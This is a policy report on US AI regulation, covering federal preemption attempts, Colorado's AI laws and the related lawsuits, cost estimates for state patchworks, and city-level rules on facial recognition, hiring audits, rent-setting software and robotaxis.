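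Recent Supreme Court decisions make a creative reading of the Communications Act even harder to defend. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute and expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims power over a question of great economic or political importance. Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, called using the act this way a "Quixotic exercise in futility," according to Bullock.

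The FCC has also lost a similar case. In 2018 it repealed its own rules on equal treatment of internet traffic, saying it lacked the authority for them, and tried to stop states from adopting replacements. A federal appeals court ruled the next year that the FCC could not impose a blanket ban on state rules in an area where it said it had no power to regulate.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a better claim to authority over AI companies. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices in most industries, and the FTC has used it against companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do. On July 1, 2026, almost four months after its deadline, the FTC (2026) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement arguing that Section 5 could displace some state AI laws.

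According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC believes that AI companies have told customers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers and do what users ask. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal may therefore be deceiving them. Honest mistakes caused by the limits of the technology do not count as deception. The FTC argues that trying to obey a state law is no defense, and that Section 5 impliedly preempts any state law that requires such deception.

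Suppose a hiring tool ranks applicants partly by how far they live from the office, which lowers the rank of people from mostly Black neighborhoods. The vendor fears a discrimination claim in Colorado, so it removes distance from the ranking. If distance had helped predict who would stay in the job, the ranking might now be less accurate than the employer expected. On the FTC's theory, the vendor could be deceiving the employer, partly because of the state law.

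However, the vendor could tell the employer what it had changed. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that truthful and clear disclosures may avoid deception. A company that makes them can obey both federal and state law, so the simplest kind of conflict preemption would not apply. The FTC could still claim obstacle preemption by arguing that Colorado's law makes hidden changes more likely. That argument is harder to win because the law does not require companies to hide changes.

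Bullock makes a similar objection to the order's description of Colorado's 2024 law. The law banned only "unlawful" discrimination, and none of its requirements appeared to make a system produce false statements. He also found no earlier case in which the FTC had used its deception rule to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

The digital-rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the agency cannot preempt state laws that Congress has left in place and that the First Amendment does not allow it to judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. Miller and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that some supporters of preemption also had free speech concerns about the proposal or thought it might not work in practice. Even a final policy statement would not normally preempt state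 laws on its own. A company or the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the FTC's preemption theory was correct.

### Colorado's 2024 law

The Colorado law that Trump singled out, SB 24-205, was the first broad state law on discrimination by AI. It covered "high-risk" systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, education, legal services or essential government services. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful differences in outcomes even if they were unintentional.

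Most of the detailed requirements applied to deployers. A bank that used AI to review loan applications would have had to adopt a risk-management policy, complete an impact assessment, and review the system every year. It would also have had to tell applicants about the system beforehand and explain how it contributed to a rejection.

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill in May 2024 but publicly expressed reservations and urged legislators to revise it before its planned start date of February 1, 2026. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session. Polis called a special session that August, but competing proposals stalled again, and legislators only postponed the start date to June 30, 2026. He then convened a working group of industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement. According to Bullock,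 Polis was so unhappy with the law that he had supported a broad federal ban on state AI laws.

### xAI and the Justice Department sue

xAI sued Colorado in federal court on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect. It made four constitutional claims:

- The law violated the First Amendment by pressuring xAI to change what its models say and by forcing it to make statements about discrimination.
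- It violated the dormant Commerce Clause by regulating conduct outside Colorado.
- It was too vague for a company to know what it had to do, which violated the guarantee of due process.
- It violated the Equal Protection Clause by treating some kinds of discrimination as acceptable and others as illegal.

After *Ross*, the commerce claim looks weak unless xAI could show that the law directly controlled transactions with no link to Colorado. The speech claim is harder to judge because courts have not settled when an AI system's output counts as its developer's speech. A rule about a score a bank uses to reject borrowers is also very different from a rule about political opinions.

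The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24, relying on equal protection alone. It objected that the law made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, such as races or sexes. Its reasoning was that a company can do this only by considering race and sex when it designs the product. The department also objected that the law exempted systems that discriminated to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

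If courts accepted the first objection, states could not require companies to avoid unintentional differences, which would also put the Illinois law on AI in hiring at risk. Courts would then have to consider whether a similar rule in federal employment law is constitutional. That rule has allowed claims over unintentional differences since a Supreme Court decision in 1971, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1991. The objection to the diversity exemption is much narrower, because a state could resolve it by deleting the exemption.

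No judge decided any of these claims before Colorado changed the law. The court suspended enforcement because legislators were likely to replace the law soon, not because it thought the law was invalid, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) explains.

### The 2026 replacement

Colorado replaced its AI Act on May 14, 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers more kinds of software than the old act, including automated tools that process personal data without using AI, but it requires much less of the companies that use them.

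| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Separate duty of reasonable care to prevent it | Existing discrimination laws apply |
| Before a decision | Risk policy, impact assessment and notice | Notice |
| After an unfavorable decision | Explanation, correction of data and a chance to appeal | Disclosure of rights to see and correct data and get human review |
| What developers give deployers | Information on uses, data and limits, including known discrimination risks | Information on uses, data, limits and updates |
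| Who enforces it | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The replacement still holds developers liable in some cases. If a developer and a deployer both contribute to illegal discrimination, each is liable according to its share of the fault, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. A developer is not liable if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer never intended. The FTC criticized these liability rules in July, arguing that they still pressure developers to alter their models' output.

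xAI's suit was still pending in October 2026, and enforcement remained suspended, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The suit challenged the 2024 act, and the replacement dropped the separate duty at the center of the equal-protection claim, so xAI would probably have to revise its case to attack the new law. If the suspension continues past January 1, companies will have duties that the attorney general cannot yet enforce.

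Colorado's attorney general scheduled a hearing for October 26 on detailed rules for the new law. Technology, banking and other business groups asked him to reconsider his proposals, partly because they would have little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

### xAI's suit in California

xAI had already sued California in December 2025, days before AB 2013, the state's law on training-data summaries, took effect. xAI argued that the summaries would reveal trade secrets, which would amount to the state taking its property without payment. It also claimed that the law compelled it to speak and was too vague.

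In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's law while the case continued, ruling that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The ruling was not a final decision on the law's validity, but developers had to keep complying. California defended its law in court and kept it in force, whereas enforcement in Colorado stopped within weeks of xAI's suit there. The difference probably has more to do with how much each state supported its law than with the strength of xAI's arguments.

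### Whether pressure changed Colorado's law

Colorado legislators had already failed twice in 2025 to agree on a rewrite of the state's AI law when Trump criticized it in December. In early April xAI sued, the Justice Department joined the suit later that month, and the governor signed a much weaker version of the law in May. Because efforts to rewrite the law began before the federal pressure, the outcome doesn't prove that the federal government can change a state law without winning in court.

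But most of the rewriting was under way before xAI sued. Polis had doubted the law since he signed it, and he convened the working group in October 2025, two months before the executive order. The group published its proposal in March 2026, weeks before the lawsuit. Legislators also had a strong reason to act that spring, because the old law would otherwise have taken effect on June 30.

Other states had also pulled back on AI regulation before the order was issued. Arnold & Porter note that in 2025 Utah narrowed its disclosure rules, Texas weakened its main AI bill, and Virginia's governor vetoed a bill as too burdensome. In each case, state politicians were responding mainly to costs and complaints within their own states.

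The lawsuit could still have affected the final negotiations. While the 2024 act was about to take effect, consumer advocates could reject a weak replacement and get the stronger law instead. Once enforcement stopped, they could no longer count on that, so a weaker bill became more attractive to them. This may have made the replacement easier to pass or somewhat weaker, but it doesn't explain why Colorado wanted to replace the law.

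Several states also regulated AI despite federal pressure. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within two weeks of the order, and Illinois passed its audit law the following summer. Connecticut adopted rules on AI in employment in 2026. It would be hard to tell whether the threat of losing broadband money deterred legislators elsewhere, because bills that are never introduced leave little evidence.

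Florida is probably a better example of successful pressure than Colorado. The Florida House refused to take up a chatbot bill after the Trump administration contacted its Republican Speaker, though the Speaker may have opposed the bill anyway. Still, the administration probably has the most influence where state leaders belong to the president's party, and it can use that influence without going to court or withholding a grant.

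## The argument for one national rule

The attempts to displace state AI laws, in Congress and outside it, rely mainly on one argument: a company that sells the same product in every state should have to follow only one set of rules. The argument combines five claims:

- State AI rules differ from one another, and some of them conflict.
- Complying with many sets of rules is expensive.
- The expense falls hardest on small companies.
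- One large state can in effect set the rule for the whole country.
- A single national rule would be better.

### Thierer's testimony

Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called for one national rule in testimony to a House subcommittee in September 2025 (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, 2025). He argued that the Constitution gives Congress the lead role in protecting trade among the states and that Congress should use that authority quickly. He said AI systems become more valuable as more people use them, so dividing the country into smaller markets would hold them back and hurt the United States in its competition with China. He accused states of importing a European style of regulation, which restricts new technology because of harms that may never happen.

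Thierer also objected to the influence of the largest states. "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation," he said. In his view, when one or two big states adopt heavy rules, companies everywhere have to meet the most aggressive of them.

He wanted Congress to bar states from regulating frontier models and their developers, and from requiring audits or impact assessments meant to prevent algorithmic bias. States would keep laws that apply to everyone, such as consumer protection laws, and could still decide how police, schools and election officials use AI. A federal working group would try to agree on common definitions for the remaining state rules.

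Thierer quoted three Democratic governors who shared his worry about a patchwork. One, Kathy Hochul of New York, had said the previous week that differing state rules were not "a model for inspiring innovation." Three months later she signed the RAISE Act, which is consistent with her earlier statement because an official can dislike a patchwork and still prefer it to having no rules.

### Rules that conflict and rules that add up

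Two state laws can differ without conflicting. The law professor Jens Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), distinguishes three situations. Sometimes one law is stricter, so a company that obeys it also obeys the other. New York's deadline for incident reports, for example, is stricter than California's. Sometimes each law requires something the other does not, but a single product can satisfy both. If one state requires a chatbot to remind children that it is not human and another requires a parent's consent, the operator can do both. The laws conflict only in the third situation, when no single product would be legal in both states.

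Most state AI laws seem to add to one another's requirements rather than conflict. New York's law on companion chatbots defines them much as California's does and imposes similar core duties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 14 more states that had passed laws on companion chatbots or something similar by July, and found that most of these laws build on New York's and California's. The states differ most on age checks and parental supervision, which are more common in Republican-backed bills.

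Even small differences in wording create legal work for companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* found that definitions of "chatbot" varied widely among the 2026 bills. The same customer-service program might therefore fall under one state's law and outside another's, and a company would need a lawyer to determine which laws apply.

*The Fragmentation Problem* (Loring, 2025), a law firm's analysis, challenges readers to explain how they would comply at once with laws in five states that use fundamentally different legal frameworks. Texas, for example, punishes an intent to discriminate, while Illinois bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. But an employer can comply with both rules by avoiding both discriminatory intent and discriminatory effects.

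These two laws probably come closest to a real conflict. Suppose the vendor of a hiring tool tried to satisfy Illinois by raising the scores of one racial group. Texas could treat that as intentional discrimination. But since 1991, federal law has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores by race, so the vendor's customers could not lawfully use such scores in Illinois either. The vendor would need a neutral solution, such as dropping a question unrelated to the job, which Texas would not object to.

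Even if two laws did conflict, a company could often offer a different version in each state, because each law generally protects people in its own state. That would not work for something the company cannot divide, such as training a model, and it might not work when people in several states use one system together. *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), from the tech trade group CCIA, gives the example of a firm whose Texas and California offices cannot share an AI tool because the states' rules conflict, but it does not name two laws that would cause this. *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, supports a federal moratorium and describes the burden as ambiguity, duplication and complex enforcement, which is probably more accurate.

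In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) examines 276 AI-related state laws from 2023 to 2025 and sees an emerging consensus. Only 33 of the laws, in 12 states, specifically regulated developers or deployers. Hayden would still accept a narrow federal preemption.

### What a patchwork costs

Complying with many similar laws still costs more than complying with one, but estimates often don't measure that difference. Suppose a company spends $100,000 to comply with the first state chatbot law, and $10,000 on legal advice and small changes for each similar law after that. Twenty state laws would cost it $290,000, while one equally strict federal law would cost $100,000, so the patchwork adds $190,000. Multiplying the cost of the first law by twenty would give $2 million, nearly seven times what the company would spend.

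The best-known estimate concerns privacy laws. In *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives funding from tech companies, calculated that fifty state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. ITIF compared the number of privacy restrictions each state had passed since 2003 with business profits, expecting industries that rely heavily on data to suffer most. It found that each additional restriction was associated with a 0.39% fall in profits.

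ITIF then applied that figure to California's 2018 privacy law, which it counted as ten restrictions, and estimated that the law would cost $46 billion a year inside California and $32 billion elsewhere. To reach $1 trillion, ITIF assumed that all fifty states would pass privacy laws over 15 years, some much stricter than others. Businesses would then pay between $98 billion and $112 billion a year because of other states' laws.

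ITIF's press release *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) compared fifty state laws with a single federal law, but the $1 trillion does not subtract what a federal law would cost the same businesses. A Nevada retailer that must delete Californians' data on request is paying an out-of-state cost, but a federal law with the same right would require it to delete anyone's data on request. The model also counts a restriction again each time another state passes it, even if the rules are identical and companies already comply. And it doesn't control for most of the other differences between states that affect profits. ITIF presents the result as a rough projection, and it is a poor guide to how much a patchwork adds to businesses' costs.

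Estimates for AI have similar problems. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-enterprise think tank, studied Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state has since replaced. It assumed the law would raise production costs by 1% in six industries, including finance, housing and health care, and used an economic model to predict that Colorado would have about 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030. The institute chose 1% to illustrate what even a small burden might do, and did not measure what any company would spend.

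Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, extended this work to the whole country. They described the institute as projecting a 1% fall in productivity, although it had only made an assumption about costs. They then calculated that the same fall nationwide could mean losing up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030. Their calculation also applied Colorado's requirements to every state, so it is little evidence of the cost of rules that differ between states.

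CCIA, which lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google according to CFO Dive, estimated that federal preemption would improve the federal budget by $600 billion through 2035. About $39 billion would come from cheaper government contracts, on the assumption that uniform rules would increase contractors' use of AI by 20%. The other $561 billion would be tax revenue from economic growth. To get that figure, CCIA took a Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast that AI will raise output by 1.5% by 2035 and attributed the whole increase to preemption. This assumes that AI would add nothing to output if state laws stayed in force.

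California's rules on automated decisions offer better evidence, because the state commissioned a study of what they would cost. The study estimated the cost at about $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year. The rules let people opt out when software largely replaces human judgment in important decisions, such as those on loans and jobs. Businesses must comply by January 1, 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Recent AI Regulatory Developments in the United States* (2026).

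Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, used the study to estimate that these rules would cost $18 billion to $28 billion over ten years. That looks far too high, since the study's annual figures add up to $2 billion to $3 billion. Rinehart also asked three chatbots how many hours a company would need in the first year. The answers from Claude and Grok were between 450 and 730 hours, compared with an official maximum of 360, and ChatGPT's was 80 to 300. He admits that compliance estimates are "notoriously unreliable." His figure is for one state's rules, and companies would still pay most of that cost if Congress adopted the same rules nationally.

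None of these studies isolates the extra cost of having many AI laws instead of one equally strict law. That cost is surely above zero and will rise as more states pass laws, but nobody has a credible figure for it.

### Small companies

The reasoning behind the claim about small companies is sound. A lawyer charges about the same to interpret a statute for a start-up with ten customers as for a company with ten million, so the start-up pays far more per customer. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* adds that small developers cannot easily block access to their products in individual states. The App Association (2025), a trade group whose sponsors include Apple, cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up about 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. But the rules in that study were meant to apply across the whole European Union, so it shows that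 regulation can be expensive even when it is uniform.

The rules that Thierer most wanted Congress to block mostly exempt small companies, because the heaviest duties in the three state frontier laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Very few start-ups could afford to train a frontier model anyway. The laws could still affect start-ups indirectly. Policy experts at Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, told S&P Global that the RAISE Act would make it harder for start-ups to build products, because it places requirements on the large models those products often depend on. The final version of the act dropped the audits that worried them, and publishing a safety framework adds little to the cost of a model that many customers share.

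Crenshaw and Richards warn that a local coffee shop owner will hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. They say that California's automated-decision rules, combined with new privacy and cybersecurity requirements, will cost small businesses in the state nearly $16,000 a year. But the California privacy law behind those rules generally covers businesses that have more than about $25 million in revenue or trade heavily in personal data. The state's study counted 52,326 covered businesses, and few coffee shops could be among them. ITIF estimated that small businesses would bear $20 billion or more a year, but it divided the costs according to payroll and also ignored such exemptions.

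Small companies have more reason to worry about laws on particular uses of AI. California's chatbot law applies to operators of any size, and the state also requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. A two-person start-up with a companion app may have customers in forty states within a week of launch. A federal law could help it, but so could a size exemption or a definition of "chatbot" shared by several states.

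### Whether companies build to the strictest rule

Advocates of one national rule often complain about both a patchwork of state laws and California's power over other states, but the two complaints are hard to combine. Crenshaw and Richards say that national companies are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws", and also that a growing patchwork is stifling them. If companies follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, they have one rule to follow, and their real objection is that it is too strict or that most Americans had no vote on it. If they follow each state's rule separately, they must pay for several versions of a product, but California's rule does not determine what they sell in Texas.

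Both complaints can be partly true. A company might train one model to satisfy the strictest state while showing different notices to users in each state. And the strictest standard may not come from a single state. If California requires reminders, Utah limits the sale of users' data and a third state requires age checks, a company that wants a single national product has to make it comply with all three rules. The company must also watch all fifty legislatures, because any of them could add a requirement.

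People usually call the spread of a strict rule through the market the "California effect". Thierer's *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”* warns of a "Sacramento Effect" in AI. The political scientist David Vogel popularized the older phrase in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, though he meant something slightly different. He argued that companies already subject to a strict rule had a reason to lobby for the same rule elsewhere, and that other governments then chose to adopt it. As Frankenreiter points out, Vogel did not claim that carmakers began to build every American car to California's emission limits while other states had weaker ones.

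Frankenreiter tested the market version of the idea on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Google and Facebook responded with new privacy policies for users everywhere, and many people expected other companies to do the same. Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week for almost two years. For 150 American sites, he and a colleague also checked by hand whether each policy met nine of the GDPR's requirements, such as a right to have personal data erased.

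By October 2018, 52 of the 150 sites promised European users most of these protections, but only 10 promised them to Americans. Many companies had deliberately limited the new rights to Europeans. Airbnb's April 2018 policy, for example, let any user ask the company to erase personal information, but by January 2019 users could do so only "in certain jurisdictions."

Frankenreiter also examined the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies. Large sites were more likely than small ones to extend European rights to all users. If the main reason for doing so were to avoid the cost of a second system, small sites should have done it more often, because they have fewer users over whom to spread that cost. He suggests that large sites may have wanted to reassure customers or discourage American regulators.

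The study has limits as evidence about AI. A company can restrict a right to erase data to some users by adding a sentence to its policy, but it cannot retrain a model for each state. Frankenreiter acknowledges that he could have missed changes to website design, which are harder to confine to one group of users. He also notes that companies may find it easier to tell Europeans from Americans than Californians from Nevadans.

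But companies have treated American states differently too. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects biometric data such as face scans, and lets people sue over violations. According to ITIF, Google's Nest left facial recognition out of its smart-home devices in Illinois, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI withdrew from the state.

Thierer's complaint is therefore most convincing for rules that affect how a company trains a model, and much less convincing for rules on notices, consent and age checks. The spread of chatbot laws fits Vogel's account better. Of the 14 states in Brennen's 2026 count, Republicans fully controlled the government in eight and Democrats in six. Much of the wording came from California and New York, but each state's own elected officials decided to use it.

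### Whether a national rule would be better

Even if every claim about the costs of a patchwork were correct, Congress could still replace it with something worse, because a uniform rule can be a bad one. The 713,000 lost jobs that the Chamber forecasts, if the figure is right, would result from applying Colorado's rule to the whole country. A mistake by one state affects fewer people, unless companies apply that state's rule everywhere.

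National uniformity can also mean a weak rule or no rule. The 2025 moratorium, for example, would have left many subjects with no AI-specific rule in any state. Thierer would let Congress consider "light-touch" federal rules on transparency or liability, but he does not make preemption depend on them. New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees*, a reply to an earlier article by Frazier and Thierer, accuses them of exaggerating the costs of regulation and minimizing the costs of having none. The estimates above almost entirely leave out the benefits of state laws, and the comparison should include any suicides or wrongful denials of medical care that those laws prevent.

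Preemption would also produce less uniformity than its supporters suggest. Thierer would keep states' general laws on consumer protection and discrimination, which vary by state. A chatbot company could still face fifty versions of the law that Megan Garcia sued under in Florida. Unpredictable lawsuits may cost some companies more than a clear rule about warnings would.

Companies may care more about predictability than uniformity. In DC Journal, the management professor Thomas Hemphill quotes Brennen's view that "what really harms innovation is regulatory uncertainty", more than complicated compliance. Hemphill adds that Trump's executive order could create uncertainty, since companies cannot tell which state laws the federal government will challenge. A stable federal statute would reduce uncertainty, but repeated failed attempts to pass one have probably increased it.

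### Security expertise and foreign bargaining

The federal government has a clear advantage in judging threats to national security. As Thierer told the subcommittee, state officials lack the classified intelligence that federal officials can see. Someone deciding whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon may need that intelligence. Thierer would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation judge these threats. Brennen reports that the Trump administration has already restricted or delayed the release of some leading models on national-security grounds.

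This expertise matters less for the frontier laws that states have passed. A state official needs no security clearance to check whether a developer published a safety framework or reported an incident on time. The expertise would matter much more if a state began to set its own limits on dangerous capabilities or forbid releases. So the argument supports federal testing of advanced models, and perhaps a ban on competing state tests, but it isn't a reason for states to stop asking developers for information.

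The App Association argues that conflicting state laws would also weaken the United States in negotiations with other countries. Only the federal government can make treaties, and a treaty can displace state law, as less formal agreements sometimes do. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court blocked a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust, because it interfered with agreements that the president had made with European governments.

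The president's power over states has limits. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that the president could not make Texas obey an international court's ruling that Congress had not given legal force. A president who promised other countries that American developers would meet a safety standard might therefore need Congress to make the promise binding. State laws would not necessarily hinder negotiations. Illinois already requires audits of leading developers, which would help American negotiators if they wanted other countries to require the same.

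## Local knowledge and the power of cities

Federal officials may know best whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon, but they are unlikely to notice that robotaxis keep blocking fire engines in San Francisco. Supporters of local regulation argue that local officials learn about such problems first, understand them better, and have to answer to the people affected.

### Hayek's argument

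In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that an economy depends on facts that no single office can collect. Many of these facts concern "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle this week or which ship has room for more cargo. A central planner would have to gather them as statistics, which leave out many of the details that matter. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions.

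Hayek was defending markets against central economic planning, not cities against states. To a shopkeeper in San Francisco, the city government is also a central authority, responsible for more than 800,000 people. His essay therefore supports leaving decisions to individuals at least as much as to cities.

Two of Hayek's qualifications also matter for AI. He accepted that a well-chosen group of experts may be best placed to use scientific knowledge, which probably includes most of what anyone knows about the dangers of frontier models. He also thought that people on the spot need some information about the wider economy, which in a market they get from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less without needing to know why. A city that writes an AI rule usually gets no similar signal about how the rule burdens people elsewhere.

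A city can regulate AI better than a state or Congress only if the relevant facts differ from place to place and city officials know them. The city also needs staff who can act on those facts and the legal power to do so. Cities have met these conditions to very different degrees.

### Police facial recognition in San Francisco

In May 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to stop the police and other city departments from using facial recognition. San Francisco was the first large American city to do this. The ordinance also required departments to get the board's approval before acquiring other surveillance technology. It did not restrict private businesses or federal agencies.

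The city clearly had the legal power to give orders to its own departments. It also needed little technical skill, since a ban is easier to check than a limit on the software's error rate.

Local facts mattered less than the argument suggests. Researchers had already shown that some facial analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and that was as true in Dallas as in San Francisco. Cities differed in how much residents trusted their police and how much surveillance they would accept. Local officials probably understand those attitudes better than Congress does.

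The ban has not completely kept the technology out of police work. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies to run at least five facial recognition searches since 2019, though none produced a match. A city cannot control a neighboring police force that owns the software. In March 2024, San Francisco voters loosened the city's broader surveillance controls by letting the police try new technology for a year before submitting a policy on it to the board.

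### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tools.

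The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's, which here is 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms one group. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer could report a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking the local law.

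For the study *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices to applicants at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these things, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. The study calls the result "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that complied but cannot tell which ones failed to.

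Employers also had a financial reason not to publish poor results. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but publishing a poor result could expose them to a discrimination suit that costs much more.

Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits from the law's first 16 months. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all such companies use software to track applicants. The city keeps no central collection, and some companies posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, erasing the earlier results.

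Many audits also lacked information about applicants' race or sex, which can hide a large difference in selection rates. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. The tool also rejects 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be 0.6.

The city did little to enforce the law in its first two years. In December 2025 the New York state comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" after an audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had waited for complaints, but when auditors called the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found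 one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The department could have asked the city's technology office for help but did not.

The misrouted calls weaken the local-knowledge argument, because living near city officials did not help applicants reach the right one. Much of the necessary information was also held outside the city. How a tool ranks people depends on its code and training data, which the vendor usually holds, and *Null Compliance* notes that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to them. The law puts duties only on employers and employment agencies, partly because the city has little power over developers based elsewhere.

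Enforcement may improve. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and under Mayor Zohran Mamdani it has gained money, staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Its commissioner, Sam Levine, ran consumer protection at the FTC during the Biden administration. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's strategy emphasized enforcing existing city laws. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

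### Bans on rent-setting software

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. For years the software drew on private data from competing landlords, which critics said helped the landlords raise rents together. San Francisco banned the sale and use of such software in 2024, and Philadelphia, Minneapolis, Berkeley and other cities followed.

The news organization ProPublica, not city officials, exposed the practice in 2022 after examining markets in several cities. But its investigation showed why local facts matter. In one Seattle neighborhood, ten property managers, all using RealPage's pricing software, ran 70% of the apartments. The software would probably affect rents much less where only a few landlords use it.

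In April 2025, shortly before Berkeley's ban was due to start, RealPage sued the city in federal court. It argued that the First Amendment protects its recommendations as speech. The city postponed enforcement. RealPage later made a similar claim against New York's statewide ban, so leaving the subject to the state does not avoid the legal problem. But a state has more lawyers, and Berkeley has only about 120,000 residents to pay for a long case.

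In November 2025 the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement that would change RealPage's product nationwide. RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, though it could still train its models on such data if it was at least a year old. A city ban can protect local renters sooner, and it may go further.

### San Francisco's robotaxis

Two California agencies decide whether robotaxis may operate, and cities can object but cannot refuse permission. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for the cars, and the Public Utilities Commission issues permits to carry passengers.

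In 2023, San Francisco objected when Waymo and Cruise wanted to charge for robotaxi rides throughout the city at all hours. The fire department had recorded 55 cases that year of robotaxis interfering with its work, for instance by stopping in front of fire engines. The California Public Utilities Commission approved the expansion in August by 3 votes to 1.

Within about a week, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire truck, and the DMV told the company to halve its fleet. In October another Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom a human driver had just hit, then dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits, in part because, it said, the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

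These events suggest that the state should have taken the city's warnings more seriously, but they do not show that the city should have had a veto. Local officials had good information about robotaxis blocking fire crews but much less about the technology's main benefit, preventing crashes, because nobody sees a crash that was avoided. Researchers at Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 57 million miles. The company has an interest in that result, but if it is roughly right, keeping Waymo out of San Francisco would have caused more injuries.

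In 2024 a bill to let California cities regulate robotaxis failed in the legislature. The state instead passed AB 1777, whose main duties began on July 1, 2026. Emergency officials can order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to direct them to leave or avoid it. Police can also send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice on to the DMV.

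AB 1777 gives the city power over the kind of problem it knows best. A fire captain knows which street is closed and does not need to understand the car's software. But the law covers only emergencies and traffic violations, and San Francisco still cannot limit how many robotaxis use its streets. The city saw another weakness in December 2025, when a power failure knocked out traffic lights and many Waymo cars stopped in the road.

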